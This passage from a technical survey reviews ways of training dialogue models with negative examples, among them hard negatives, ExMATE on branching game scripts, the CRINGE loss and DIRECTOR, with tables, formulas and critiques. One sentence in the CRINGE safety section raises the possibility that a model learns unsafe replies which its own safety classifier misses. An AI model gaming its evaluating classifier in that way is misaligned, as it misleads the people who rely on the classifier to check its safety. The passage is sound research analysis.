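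The first method, mask-and-fill, blanks out at least two parts of a relevant sentence. A model trained to fill gaps to suit a conversation then fills them to suit a different one. For example, in the reply "I enjoyed a … at the …" to the question "Did you enjoy your stay at our hotel?", the model puts "marriage" where the hotel should be. To avoid recreating a good reply, the program bars the original words and makes their ten closest matches a hundred times less probable. It also discards results that differ from the original by fewer than two content words.

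In the second method, a model writes a whole reply from a keyword. For the question "How long did it take you to get your license?", the model receives the word "license" and an unrelated conversation about visiting a park, and writes "We will bring our license and documents." In a variant, the program replaces about half the keywords with related words, such as "holidays" for "christmas".

Gupta and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on each kind of negative, mixed with random replies. The adversarial test uses the human-written negatives from DailyDialog++. The next column shows how well the classifiers' scores correlate with human ratings of 1,500 replies, nearly all from chatbots. The last column shows how many of 500 supposed negatives were good replies.

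| Negatives in training | Adversarial test | Correlation with ratings | Good replies among 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| random replies | 77.8% | 0.30 | 5 |
| good replies with words swapped by rules | 77.2% | 0.32 | – |
| similar replies found by a search engine | 84.4% | 0.31 | 10 |
| mask-and-fill | 87.5% | 0.34 | 3 |
| keywords and related words | 87.0% | 0.38 | 4 |
| human-written | 91.2% | 0.35 | 2 |

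Human-written negatives gave the best results on the test that people had written in the same way, while the keyword method gave the best results on real chatbot output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to invent the mistakes that models make, such as replying from the wrong speaker's point of view. Consistent with this, negatives made by swapping words were useless on the adversarial test but helped somewhat in rating chatbots, perhaps because chatbots often get a name or number wrong. However, the differences in correlation are small, and all the correlations are modest.

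The number of good replies found among the negatives depends on who judges them. Gupta and colleagues found 5 in 500 random replies, whereas Sai and colleagues had found about 25 in a similar sample. When Gupta and colleagues searched for similar replies instead of picking them at random, the number doubled, and a better search engine would presumably find even more. A classifier can tolerate a few wrong labels, but penalising a good reply directly teaches a generator not to give it.

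Newer language models can produce subtler faults on request. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates conversations for testing automatic judges, tells a model to contradict an earlier turn by shifting a qualifier, for instance from "primary factor" to "one of several factors". To remove the surface clues that made DECODE's contradictions easy to spot, the instructions forbid obvious reversals and repeating the earlier claim just before contradicting it.

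Small evaluation models are also still trained on hard negatives. *DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains one to place good replies closer to the context than adversarial ones, then passes its output to a large language model. The paper observes that large models handle bad replies well but have trouble with the variety of good ones, which the small model helps with.

### Five ways to spoil a task bot's turn

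A task bot helps a user with a job such as booking a restaurant. It keeps a record of what the user wants, called a belief state, and uses it to search a database before replying. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (Zhang, 2025) sorts the bad turns in 200 conversations between people and such bots into five categories. A program then makes examples of each fault from good turns. The table gives invented examples for a user who asks for a restaurant's address and phone number.

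| Fault | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| repetition | repeats the bot's previous reply | recommends the restaurant again |
| inconsistency | substitutes a random reply | "What price range would you like?" |
| partial information | drops one of the requested facts | gives only the address |
| non-fluency | repeats random words | "The address address is is …" |
| misunderstanding | substitutes a random belief state and reply | records a request for cheap Chinese food and suggests a place |

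Zhang uses these negatives to train a reward model, which estimates the probability q that a turn is good. For one good and one bad turn, its loss is

L = − log q(good turn) − log(1 − q(bad turn))

The second term has the same form as the unlikelihood loss, but q is a rating of a finished turn, not the probability that the bot writes it, so this step doesn't change the bot.

The bot then goes online and talks to users. The reward model gives each logged turn a reward R of 1 or −1, and the bot trains on

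L = − R Σₜ log p(yₜ)

where the yₜ are the tokens of the belief state and the reply. With a reward of 1, this is likelihood training. With −1, it is the raw log-probability penalty that He and Glass used. The artificial faults therefore never reach the bot directly, and the penalty falls on turns from its own conversations.

With 30 real conversations per task, the share of test dialogues in which the bot answered every request rose from 33.0% to 36.0% for tourist attractions, from 54.5% to 60.1% for trains and from 29.5% to 33.5% for hotels. In about 100 conversations with each version of the restaurant bot, people completed their task 43% of the time, compared with 32% before. That gap is large but could be due to chance at this sample size. People's average rating of the replies' appropriateness and fluency stayed at 4.13 out of 5. Zhang did not test the five categories separately or measure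 what the negative rewards added to the positive ones, so the improvement may come mostly from reinforcing good turns.

### Using a classifier's negatives to train a generator

A classifier can learn from any bad reply that it would mistake for a good one, but a generator benefits only from bad replies it might otherwise have given. If a generator would almost never answer a remark about push-ups with "Push up the window", the unlikelihood loss on that reply barely changes the model, and the raw penalty mostly moves probability among other words. DECODE's fluent, on-topic contradictions are therefore more promising for training generators than the negatives in DailyDialog++, though Sato and colleagues' results suggest that they still don't cover many of the contradictions a chatbot would produce.

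Another difficulty is that the DailyDialog++ negatives share words with their contexts. A generator could reduce its penalty by avoiding those words, which good replies also need. DailyDialog++ offers some protection by including five good replies to each context, but DECODE has no such replies to the same contexts. DECODE's annotators marked which earlier utterances the ending contradicts, but not which words in the ending are wrong, so a simple penalty would apply to "to me" as well as "delicious". Researchers have since trained generators on DECODE with the CRINGE loss (covered in a later section), and others have used language models to write counterfactual edits.

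Zhang's method avoids the mismatch by using the artificial negatives only to train a judge, which then marks the generator's own replies. The generator's training therefore depends on the judge's accuracy. With DECODE's best detector as the judge, three out of four penalties would go to replies that people did not consider contradictory.

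## CausalDialogue and negatives taken from branching conversations

Many video games let the player choose what a character says next, so their scripts contain several versions of the same conversation. In *CausalDialogue*, Tuan, Albalak and colleagues (2022) used such scripts as a source of negative examples. If two conversations are identical except for the last turn, the replies to that turn should usually differ. Tuan and colleagues therefore treat each reply as a positive example after the turn it was written for and a negative example after the other turn, so nobody has to write bad replies or label contradictions.

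CausalDialogue uses "agility" to mean the ability to adapt a reply to a small change in the conversation. Its loss function, ExMATE, improved results on the paper's own measure of agility, but human ratings barely changed.

### Branching scripts from a game

The scripts come from a fan-run wiki for *Fire Emblem: Three Houses*, a role-playing game with about 40 main characters. Some are mostly conversations between two characters about their relationship. Others can involve more speakers and usually advance the plot.

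The dataset stores each conversation as a directed acyclic graph, a set of utterances joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each arrow points from an utterance to a possible reply. A fork is an utterance with several possible replies. A collider is a reply that can follow several different utterances, presumably because the story often continues the same way whatever the player chose.

To add everyday language, Tuan and colleagues took 1,200 openings from the two-character conversations. For each opening, three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each wrote the next utterance, using a short profile of the character about to speak. One or two other workers then answered each new utterance as another character. Three rounds of writing produced about 13,000 utterances.

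The workers flagged openings that had already come to an end or that required too much knowledge of the game, and a program flagged possibly offensive text. Players of the game and machine-learning researchers then checked all the new utterances for fluency, coherence and ethics. These checks concern each reply in its own branch. The penalty is based on the assumption that a reply would not suit the other branch, but Tuan and colleagues do not describe any check of this.

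| Part of the dataset | Conversations | Branches | Utterances | Words per utterance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly two characters | 794 | 1,633 | 33,247 | 18.4 |
| two or more characters, plot | 1,528 | 1,298 | 13,858 | 17.8 |
| crowd-written extensions | 623 | 2,378 | 15,728 | 11.8 |
| reported total | 2,322 | 4,866 | 46,109 | 16.5 |

The extensions include the openings they start from, so the parts overlap. But the first two parts alone have about 1,000 more utterances than the reported total, so these sizes are best read as approximate. The training, validation and test sets contain 3,457, 741 and 715 dialogues, apparently with each branch counted separately.

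### The same reply after two different turns

In one conversation, Ignatz tells Lysithea that he is on cooking duty and has to buy groceries in town. Lysithea can then remark "That sounds like quite a task!" or ask "Would you like some company?" A model trained to maximize likelihood answered the remark with "You're right." and the question with "Yes, I'd love to." If people had written these two replies, the fork would yield four training examples.

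| Lysithea's last turn | Ignatz's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Would you like some company?" | "Yes, I'd love to." | positive |
| "That sounds like quite a task!" | "Yes, I'd love to." | negative |
| "That sounds like quite a task!" | "You're right." | positive |
| "Would you like some company?" | "You're right." | negative |

All four labels are sensible, but the conversation has two more versions. In one, Lysithea offers to come and help, and in the other she decides to come because she would worry about him. A reply such as "Thank you, that's very kind" would suit both of these turns and the question about company. If a writer used it after only one of the three, ExMATE could penalise it after the other two.

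### From a treatment effect to a loss

In medicine, the average treatment effect is the average difference between patients' outcomes with a treatment and the outcomes they would have had without it. Tuan and colleagues apply this idea to a fork. Let h be the shared history, x₁ and x₂ the two last turns, and y₁ and y₂ the replies to them. The "treatment" is the choice of last turn, and the "outcome" is the probability that the model assigns to a reply. Adding the effects for both replies gives

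ATE = E[ p(y₁ | h, x₁) − p(y₁ | h, x₂) + p(y₂ | h, x₂) − p(y₂ | h, x₁) ]

To maximise this quantity, training has to raise the probability of each reply after its own turn and lower it after the other turn. Tuan and colleagues replace the positive terms with the usual logarithms, which gives this loss for each reply:

L = − log p(y | h, x) + p(y | h, x′)

Here x is the turn that y replies to. The other turn, x′, follows the same history, but the dataset does not list y as a reply to it. The first term is for likelihood training, and the second is the penalty, with a weight of 1.

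ExMATE stands for "exponential maximum average treatment effect". Tuan and colleagues write the penalty as exp(log p(y | h, x′)), which equals the probability p(y | h, x′). Programs normally work with the log-probability of a reply, so they must take the exponential to recover the probability. Without the exponential, the penalty would be He and Glass's raw penalty, log p, whose slope of 1/p would dominate the loss when p is small, whereas the slope of p is always 1.

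The vegetarian example becomes a fork if either "I eat everything" or "I am a vegetarian" comes before "For dinner I had", and the next word is the whole reply. A person wrote "steak" in the first branch and "tofu" in the second, so ExMATE penalises "steak" after "I am a vegetarian". With the learning rate still at 1, each logit changes by the amount it would under the raw penalty, multiplied by 0.40, the probability of "steak".

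| Next word | Before | Logit change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| steak | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.32 |
| tofu | 0.30 | +0.12 | 0.35 |
| soup | 0.20 | +0.08 | 0.22 |
| gravel | 0.10 | +0.04 | 0.11 |

The penalty alone makes "gravel" more likely. But a fork also contains a human reply to the vegetarian's turn, so likelihood training raises "tofu" in the same context. Together, the two terms push "tofu" up by 0.82, "steak" down by 0.64, "soup" down by 0.12 and "gravel" down by 0.06. With one-word replies and equal weights, words that nobody wrote always fall. Under the unlikelihood loss, they can rise if the bad word is probable enough.

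ExMATE is also the mildest of the three penalties covered so far. If a bad word has probability p, the raw penalty lowers its logit by 1 − p, the unlikelihood loss by p, and ExMATE by p(1 − p).

| Probability of the bad word | Raw penalty | Unlikelihood loss | ExMATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

ExMATE's push never exceeds 0.25, and is weak both for rare words and for words the model is nearly certain of.

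### Why the penalty almost vanishes for long replies

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | h, x′) = p(y₁ | h, x′) × p(y₂ | h, x′, y₁) × …

In this formula, y₁ and y₂ are the first and second tokens of one reply. One of Tuan and colleagues' models had a perplexity of 15.4 on human replies, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.065 per token. At that rate, a five-token reply has a probability of about one in 900,000, and a 16-token reply about one in 10¹⁹. The average utterance in the dataset has 16.5 words.

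The penalty's gradient is the raw penalty's gradient multiplied by this probability, so for a typical reply it is nearly zero. As written, ExMATE should therefore produce almost the same model as likelihood training, except where replies are only a word or two long. The unlikelihood loss avoids this problem because it applies to each token separately, and a token such as "steak" can have a probability of 0.40 at its position even if the whole sentence is extremely improbable.

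The penalty would have a noticeable effect if the program averaged the log-probability over the n tokens of the reply before applying the exponential:

exp( (1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | h, x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) = 1 / perplexity

This value would be about 0.06 for a reply of any length. Common training libraries average over tokens by default, so Tuan and colleagues may have used this version. But their formulas do not divide by length, and they do not mention averaging in their training details. If they did average, ExMATE amounts to likelihood training plus a raw log-probability penalty, at about 6% of full strength, on every token of the reply.

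### Results with DialoGPT and T5

Tuan and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT (117 million parameters), which was pretrained on Reddit conversations, and T5 (250 million parameters), which was pretrained on general web text. They fine-tuned each model with and without the penalty. The models predicted both the next speaker and what that speaker would say.

The measure of agility, called confidence causal-effect (CCE), is the average of

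PPL(y′ | h, x) − PPL(y | h, x)

where PPL is perplexity, y is a reply to the turn x, and y′ is a reply that the dataset lists only after a different turn. A higher value means that the model finds replies from the wrong branch more surprising than replies from the right one. In the table, BLEU-1 measures the overlap of single words with human replies, and the models generated text by sampling at a temperature of 0.5.

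| Model | Training | Perplexity | Agility (CCE) | BLEU-1 | Distinct two-word sequences | Correct speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | likelihood | 18.9 | 2.33 | 17.0 | 9.1% | 31.0% |
| DialoGPT | ExMATE | 19.0 | 2.68 | 15.5 | 9.7% | 31.2% |
| T5 | likelihood | 15.4 | 1.39 | 12.7 | 10.9% | 74.7% |
| T5 | ExMATE | 15.4 | 1.50 | 12.6 | 10.7% | 74.8% |
| people | – | – | – | 48.9 | 11.1% | 100% |

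Agility rose by 15% for DialoGPT and 8% for T5, but the models still barely distinguished the branches. For T5 trained by likelihood, moving a reply to the wrong branch raised the reply's perplexity from 15.4 to about 16.8. With ExMATE, it rose to about 16.9.

Tuan and colleagues conclude that ExMATE also improves diversity and speaker prediction without making the models less fluent, but their results give this little support. DialoGPT's BLEU-1 fell with all three decoding methods they tried, by up to 2.2 points. T5 produced fewer distinct two-word sequences with two of the three methods. With top-k sampling, both models' responses were already more varied than human ones before the penalty, so a further rise is not clearly an improvement. Speaker prediction accuracy changed by at most about half a percentage point. They trained each model only once, so differences this small could be due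 to chance.

The rise in agility is difficult to interpret because the metric is so close to the loss. If the program averages over tokens, the loss equals

L = log PPL(y | h, x) + 1 / PPL(y | h, x′)

Training therefore lowers the perplexity of replies in the right branch and raises it for replies in the wrong one, and CCE is the difference between these two perplexities. The improvement carries over to unseen test conversations. But CCE, like the selection accuracy in Li and colleagues' contradiction experiments, only scores ready-made replies.

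The metric also depends on the overall level of perplexity, so doubling a model's perplexity on every reply would double its score. Tuan and colleagues therefore advise comparing only models with similar perplexities, and T5's lower score does not mean that it is less agile than DialoGPT.

### Human ratings

For 100 dialogues, three workers each rated from 1 to 5 how well the replies reflected a difference in the preceding turn. They saw a shared history, two different last turns, and the replies to both.

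| Replies from | Agility | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| likelihood training | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.63 |
| ExMATE | 3.40 | 3.74 | 3.59 |
| people | 3.49 | 3.72 | 3.78 |

Tuan and colleagues report no significance tests or measures of spread. If each model received 300 ratings with a standard deviation of one point, a difference would have to exceed about 0.16 to be significant. No difference between the two models is that large. The largest is the 0.14 gain in informativeness, while agility, which the method is meant to improve, rose by only 0.04. The ratings are also a coarse measure, since even human replies scored only 0.13 higher for agility than the likelihood model's.

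The fall in coherence is equally small, but Tuan and colleagues plausibly attribute it to penalizing natural sentences. In the conversation about groceries, the ExMATE model answered the remark about the task with "I'm not sure I can handle it", which is more specific than "You're right." It answered the offer of company with "Yes, I'm a bit tired of the whole thing", which is more specific than "Yes, I'd love to" but fits the question less well. These replies match the pattern in the ratings, though two examples are too few to prove it.

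All the models also confused the speakers, and with greedy decoding they often fell back on phrases such as "I'm not sure". In one case of confusion, Lysithea offered to help and a likelihood-trained model had Ignatz answer "I'm going to help cook", which sounds like something she would say.

### Whether the method is causal

Researchers normally estimate a treatment effect that exists independently of their model. In ExMATE, the outcome is the probability the model assigns to a reply, and training changes the model until the effect is large. The same would happen if the replies were shuffled randomly between branches, because the loss would strengthen the link between each turn and whichever reply followed it. Tuan and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation ends in likelihood training combined with "a subtraction of specific negative samples". The causal language motivates the choice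 of negatives but doesn't make them more reliable.

Forks could help answer a real causal question, namely how much changing the last turn changes people's replies. People also answer the same turn in different ways, so a researcher would have to compare the differences between replies to different turns with the differences between replies to the same turn. This should be possible because the dataset contains several replies to many of its turns, but Tuan and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

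A reply's absence from a branch is weak evidence that the reply would be wrong there. The loss never penalises a collider, which is a reply that the dataset lists after both turns. However, the crowdworkers only split branches and never joined them, so a good reply to both turns would escape the penalty only if two crowdworkers happened to write the same words. Nie and colleagues also placed one reply in two contexts when they deleted contradicted turns in DECODE, but annotators had confirmed that the reply was bad in one of those contexts.

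### Datasets that mark what a reply depends on

Other researchers have asked people which earlier utterances a reply depends on. If a reply does not depend on the last turn, it should remain acceptable when that turn is changed, and ExMATE would be wrong to penalise it. *Less is More* (Feng, Qu and Haffari, 2023) introduced CGDIALOG, a set of 1,494 replies and their histories from 160 conversations. Half of the conversations come from ESConv, which contains emotional-support chats, and half from Multi-Session Chat, in which two people talk over several sessions. Annotators highlighted the "direct causes" of each reply, meaning the text without which the reply would have no basis. An expert corrected the annotations and agreed closely with the annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

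The last utterance was a direct cause of more than 95% of replies in Multi-Session Chat, but only a little over 80% in ESConv. In one support conversation, a student says that online learning during the pandemic has become too much. Three turns later, after the student says that many people are stressed, the supporter asks "How long are you doing the online school?" The question depends on the earlier complaint and would still make sense after a different last remark. In conversations like these, nearly a fifth of the negatives taken from forks could be good replies simply because they don't depend on the last utterance. Others could be good because both turns at the fork contain whatever the reply depends on, as when Lysithea offers her company in two different ways. Game scripts may have fewer such cases, since writers often create a branch to write a different response.

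Feng and colleagues also tested whether models rely on the same utterances as people. They fine-tuned a small version of the Blender chatbot on full conversation histories. They then removed either the direct causes or an equal number of other utterances, and used BLEU to compare the model's replies with its replies to the full history. A score of 1 would mean that the reply was unchanged.

| Collection | Removed from the history | Perplexity of the human reply | Overlap with the model's original reply |
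|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | nothing | 12.2 | – |
| ESConv | direct causes | 12.4 | 0.86 |
| ESConv | as many other utterances | 13.1 | 0.48 |
| Multi-Session Chat | nothing | 48.3 | – |
| Multi-Session Chat | direct causes | 48.8 | 0.95 |
| Multi-Session Chat | as many other utterances | 49.7 | 0.39 |

Removing the text that people were responding to left the model's reply almost the same, while removing other text changed it much more. The differences between the two kinds of removal are significant for overlap but not for perplexity. Since the last utterance is usually a direct cause of the reply, the result supports the diagnosis behind ExMATE that likelihood-trained models adapt too little to what the other person has just said.

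*Less is More* proposes ConSTrain, which changes the generator's input and trains it without negative replies. The method assumes that the last utterance is always a cause of the reply and that at most one earlier utterance is too. A classifier estimates whether an earlier utterance adds information about the reply beyond what the last one provides. It is trained first on the annotated conversations, then on its own confident predictions for unlabelled ones, but only for utterances two or three turns before the reply. The generator is trained on the last utterance and the earlier one that the classifier selects. In use, the generator writes a candidate reply for each possible earlier utterance, and the classifier picks one.

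The classifier found the utterances annotated as direct causes with an F1 score of 0.70 on ESConv and 0.73 on Multi-Session Chat. Always choosing the last two utterances scored 0.61 and 0.65 on the same datasets.

Five workers then compared ConSTrain's replies in 100 conversations with those of Blender models given different parts of the history. Each score below is the number of times workers preferred the other model minus the number of times they preferred ConSTrain. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

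| What the other model read | Relevance, ESConv | Relevance, Multi-Session Chat | Informativeness, ESConv | Informativeness, Multi-Session Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the last utterance | −4 | −7 | −15* | −25* |
| the last three utterances | −31* | −4 | −31* | −8 |
| the whole history | −38* | −80* | −16* | −30* |

ConSTrain clearly beat the model given the whole history, but its replies were not significantly more relevant than those of a model given only the last utterance. On Multi-Session Chat, they were not significantly better in any respect than those of a model given the last three utterances. Much of the gain in relevance may therefore come from shortening the input, which needs no causal annotation. Newer models also handle long histories better than the 400-million-parameter Blender used here, so the benefit might be smaller today.

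The annotations have also helped to judge replies. In *CausalScore*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) extended the dataset to 2,444 replies and used classifiers to score how strongly a reply depends on its history. The score correlated with human judgements of relevance at 0.26 to 0.31 on three collections, compared with at most 0.05 for ratings by GPT-4. The human labels seem to matter, since a simplified version of the score correlated at 0.20 to 0.29 when it used the annotated causes, but only at about 0.10 to 0.15 when the classifier treated the last two utterances as the causes.

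A third dataset, Causalogue, starts from known dependencies. Chen, Yang and Du (2024), in *Towards Causal Relationship in Indefinite Data*, argue that causal labels on real conversations are too subjective. They had GPT-4 write four-utterance conversations and controlled which earlier utterances it saw when writing each new one. GPT-4 could not respond directly to an utterance it had not seen, so these labels are more plausibly causal than ExMATE's negatives. Two annotators then checked the conversations, with a kappa of 0.92, and Chen and colleagues kept the 1,638 on which both agreed. Agreement was high partly because the conversations are short and deliberately clear. Even so, their model scored only 0.69 at distinguishing real links from absent ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

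*CICERO* (Ghosal, Shen and colleagues, 2022) also annotates causes in dialogue, as one of five kinds of inference. Research on reward models uses "causal" in yet another sense, for rubrics of the qualities that should determine a reply's score. A later section covers these rubrics.

None of these studies used cause labels to choose negative examples. A developer could do so by penalising a reply from the other branch only if it depends on the turn that changed. For forks without human labels, a classifier would have to decide this, and a score that correlates with human judgement at about 0.3 would still leave many good replies among the negatives. Showing people the reply after the other turn and asking whether it fits would be more reliable, but it gives up the main attraction of forks, which is that they provide negatives without human labelling.

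## The CRINGE loss and learning from labelled replies

The CRINGE loss (short for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration") penalises each word of a bad reply by training the model to rank it below another word that already has a high probability. It needs only replies labelled good or bad, and the labels can come from paid annotators, a classifier or the people who chat with the model. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested it on unsafe replies, contradictions and general conversation, where it beat the unlikelihood loss on most measures. Meta later used it to train a 175-billion-parameter chatbot on feedback from the public.

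### A replacement for each bad word

Good replies train the model by likelihood as usual. For each token of a bad reply, the program takes the k most probable tokens at that position, leaves out the bad one, and draws one of the rest at random in proportion to their probabilities. Adolphs and colleagues set k to 5. If s⁻ is the logit of the bad token and s⁺ the logit of the token drawn, the loss is

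L_CRINGE = − log( e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + e^(s⁻)) ) = log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺))

The fraction is the probability that the drawn token would have if the model could choose only between these two tokens. The full loss is the likelihood loss plus L_CRINGE multiplied by a penalty weight α.

In the vegetarian example, suppose the program draws "tofu" as the alternative to "steak". Between these two words alone, "steak" has a probability of 0.40/0.70, or 0.57. One step at a learning rate of 1 therefore lowers the logit of "steak" by 0.57, raises that of "tofu" by 0.57 and leaves the other logits unchanged.

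| Next word | Before | Logit change, unlikelihood | After | Logit change, CRINGE | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steak | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.28 | −0.57 | 0.21 |
| tofu | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.38 | +0.57 | 0.50 |
| soup | 0.20 | +0.133 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.19 |
| gravel | 0.10 | +0.067 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.09 |

The unlikelihood loss raises the probability of "gravel" along with that of the good words, and something similar happens in real models. When Zhang and colleagues combined that loss with likelihood training, the model tended to put stray "??" tokens in its text.

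CRINGE avoids this only because of the cut-off at k. If k were large enough to include "gravel", the program would draw it one time in six and raise its logit by 0.80 each time, an average rise of 0.13 per draw, which is twice as much as under the unlikelihood loss. With a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the top five rarely include nonsense if the model is fluent.

The method thus assumes that the alternatives the model rates most likely are good. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge this and have not fully analysed how the results depend on the quality of the model. The assumption seems riskier for meaning than for fluency. After "I am a vegetarian. For dinner I had", a model that gives "steak" a high probability may do the same for "chicken", and CRINGE would then replace one contradiction with another. Like the earlier penalties, CRINGE applies to every token of the bad reply,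 including harmless ones such as "for" and "I".

CRINGE also differs from the unlikelihood loss in how strongly it pushes down a bad word. If the bad word has probability p and the alternative has probability q, CRINGE's push is p/(p + q). When both probabilities are 0.05, CRINGE pushes by 0.50 and the unlikelihood loss by only 0.05, so CRINGE acts strongly on a bad word that is one of many about equally likely options. Once "steak" has fallen to 0.01 and "tofu" is at 0.495, CRINGE's push is only 0.02.

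### Generating, labelling and retraining

The full method repeats the training on the model's own output:

1. Train the model on the labelled replies until it stops improving.
2. Let it reply to the contexts in the original training data.
3. Label the new replies good or bad, and add them to the data.
4. Train again.

Adolphs and colleagues used a classifier to label the replies, although people could do it, and ran at most two rounds. The second round supplies mistakes that the model makes itself, which are often missing from human-written negatives. It can also correct a bad alternative from the first round. If the first round replaced "steak" with "chicken", the classifier may flag "chicken" in the second.

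### Re-ranking and DIRECTOR

The main alternatives use a classifier at generation time. Re-ranking applies the classifier to finished replies, while the earlier methods FUDGE and PACER use a separate classifier to re-rank the ten most probable tokens at every step.

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, built the classifier into the language model. The network has two output layers, called heads. One gives the usual probability of each next token. The other estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that the reply would be acceptable if that token came next. The model then picks tokens from the combined distribution

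p(token) ∝ p_language(token) × p_acceptable(token)^γ

where γ sets the influence of the classifier, and an operator can change it after training. Suppose γ is 1 and the second head gives "steak" 0.1 and every other word 0.9. The probability of "steak" falls from 0.40 to 0.07, but that of "gravel" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, because a classifier trained on contradictions has no reason to object to it.

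The second head is hard to train because each labelled text provides a label for only one token per position, so Arora and colleagues tried pulling its outputs for all other tokens toward 0.5. This raised the share of safe replies from 90.3% to 93.3%. DIRECTOR is fast because its heads share a network. In the safety test, it took 0.32 seconds per reply, compared with 0.23 for the plain model, 2.0 for FUDGE and 3.7 for PACER. People judged 107 of 150 DIRECTOR replies safe, compared with 54 of the plain model's. CRINGE has the practical advantage of leaving the network's design and the way it generates text unchanged.

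### Results for safe and consistent replies

The first two tasks both used a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot chatbot pretrained on Reddit, where people often answer insults with insults. For the safety task, Adolphs and colleagues trained it on labelled collections of safe and toxic text, then gave it toxic comments from Wikipedia to answer. For the contradiction task, they used DECODE, in which crowdworkers wrote the contradictions. Classifiers judged the replies in both tasks. The F1 scores, given here out of 100, were measured on ordinary small talk from ConvAI2.

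| Method | Safe replies | F1 | Non-contradictory replies | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 59.4% | 15.9 | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 15.4 | 88.0% | 16.3 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 15.5 | 91.5% | 17.7 |
| re-ranking | 74.6% | 15.3 | 87.0% | 17.1 |
| unlikelihood loss | 86.7% | 16.5 | 92.3% | 18.0 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 16.4 | 94.7% | 17.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 | 95.3% | 18.4 |
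| CRINGE, full method | 99.9% | 16.6 | 96.5% | 18.4 |

After one round of training, CRINGE clearly beats the unlikelihood loss on safety and roughly matches DIRECTOR. The second round nearly eliminates the remaining unsafe replies. On contradictions, the gap between the unlikelihood loss and full CRINGE is only about four points. The figures for re-ranking, FUDGE and PACER come from Arora and colleagues. Their DIRECTOR results were a few points lower than those in the rerun, so small differences from these three methods mean little.

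The same safety classifier labelled the second-round training data and scored the final replies, so the model could have learned to produce unsafe replies that the classifier misses. Adolphs and colleagues therefore also checked the replies with the Perspective API, a separate service that rates text for toxicity. It rated 77.2% of the baseline's replies safe, compared with 93.8% for the unlikelihood loss, 97.5% for one round of CRINGE, 99.9% for the full method and 100% for DIRECTOR. CRINGE still improves on the baseline by this measure, but it no longer scores higher than DIRECTOR.

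The contradiction results have no comparable check. When Nie and colleagues re-ranked replies with a DECODE detector, the detector's count of contradictions fell much further than people's count, so the 96.5% for CRINGE may also be too high.

A model can also avoid faults by saying very little. The CRINGE model replied to one obscene remark with sympathy, asked "Do you have any pets?" and mentioned having a cat. In a DECODE conversation, it played a character in jail for stealing gum. When asked about a previous offence, it answered "I stole... I got in trouble. What about you? What do you do?" The F1 scores cannot rule this out, because even a meaningless string of common words can score well.

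### Feedback from conversation partners

The third task used FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), which Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*. Crowdworkers proposed 1,108 tasks for a chatbot with internet access, such as finding hypoallergenic breeds of small dog. Others then tried to complete a task with a chatbot and gave feedback after each of its turns. They marked the reply as satisfactory or not and described any problem in their own words. They also indicated whether the problem was the search query, the use of the results or something else, and supplied a better query, a relevant passage or a better reply. The conversation continued with the correction, so that a poor chatbot wouldn't get stuck. FITS has about 22,000 conversations, and people marked roughly half of the chatbots' replies as satisfactory.

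Xu, Ung and colleagues compared ways of using this feedback in two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, each with about three billion parameters. The table shows the share of replies that people marked as good in new conversations.

| Feedback used | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| good/bad labels, re-ranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| good/bad labels, DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
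| better replies written by people | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| corrections to searches and their use | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| these corrections and good/bad labels, DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Labels alone helped both chatbots, and adding them to the corrections raised the share of good replies by another 5.0 points for one and 2.4 for the other. This is useful evidence because the people in the conversation judged the replies. But the labels were less useful than the corrections, which show what was wrong with a reply and how to fix it.

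Adolphs and colleagues then trained BlenderBot 2 on the good/bad labels with several losses. They measured how much the model's replies overlapped in wording with human-written replies, and the model's perplexity on those human-written replies. "Unseen topics" are tasks that did not occur in training.

| Method | F1, all test data | F1, unseen topics | Perplexity, unseen topics |
|---|---|---|---|
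| BlenderBot 2 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| re-ranking | 16.0 | 16.3 | – |
| DIRECTOR, heads sharing parameters | 17.5 | 18.2 | 11.2 |
| unlikelihood loss | 17.5 | 18.5 | 9.0 |
| CRINGE, one round | 17.8 | 18.4 | 9.6 |
| CRINGE, full method | 17.8 | 17.8 | 11.6 |

CRINGE scored 0.3 points higher than the unlikelihood loss, a difference too small to show that its replies are better. On unseen topics, the unlikelihood loss did better than full CRINGE on both measures. The second round improved results on familiar topics but worsened them on unseen ones, where it also made human replies less probable than they were before any of this training. Adolphs and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause.

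Even the larger rise from 14.9 may have little to do with the penalties. In the examples, the original BlenderBot 2 often answers a request with a question. When a user asked for the best studio monitors, it asked what music they liked, while the trained models named a product. A model could learn to answer requests directly by training on the good replies alone, but Adolphs and colleagues report no model trained that way.

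### Feedback from the public

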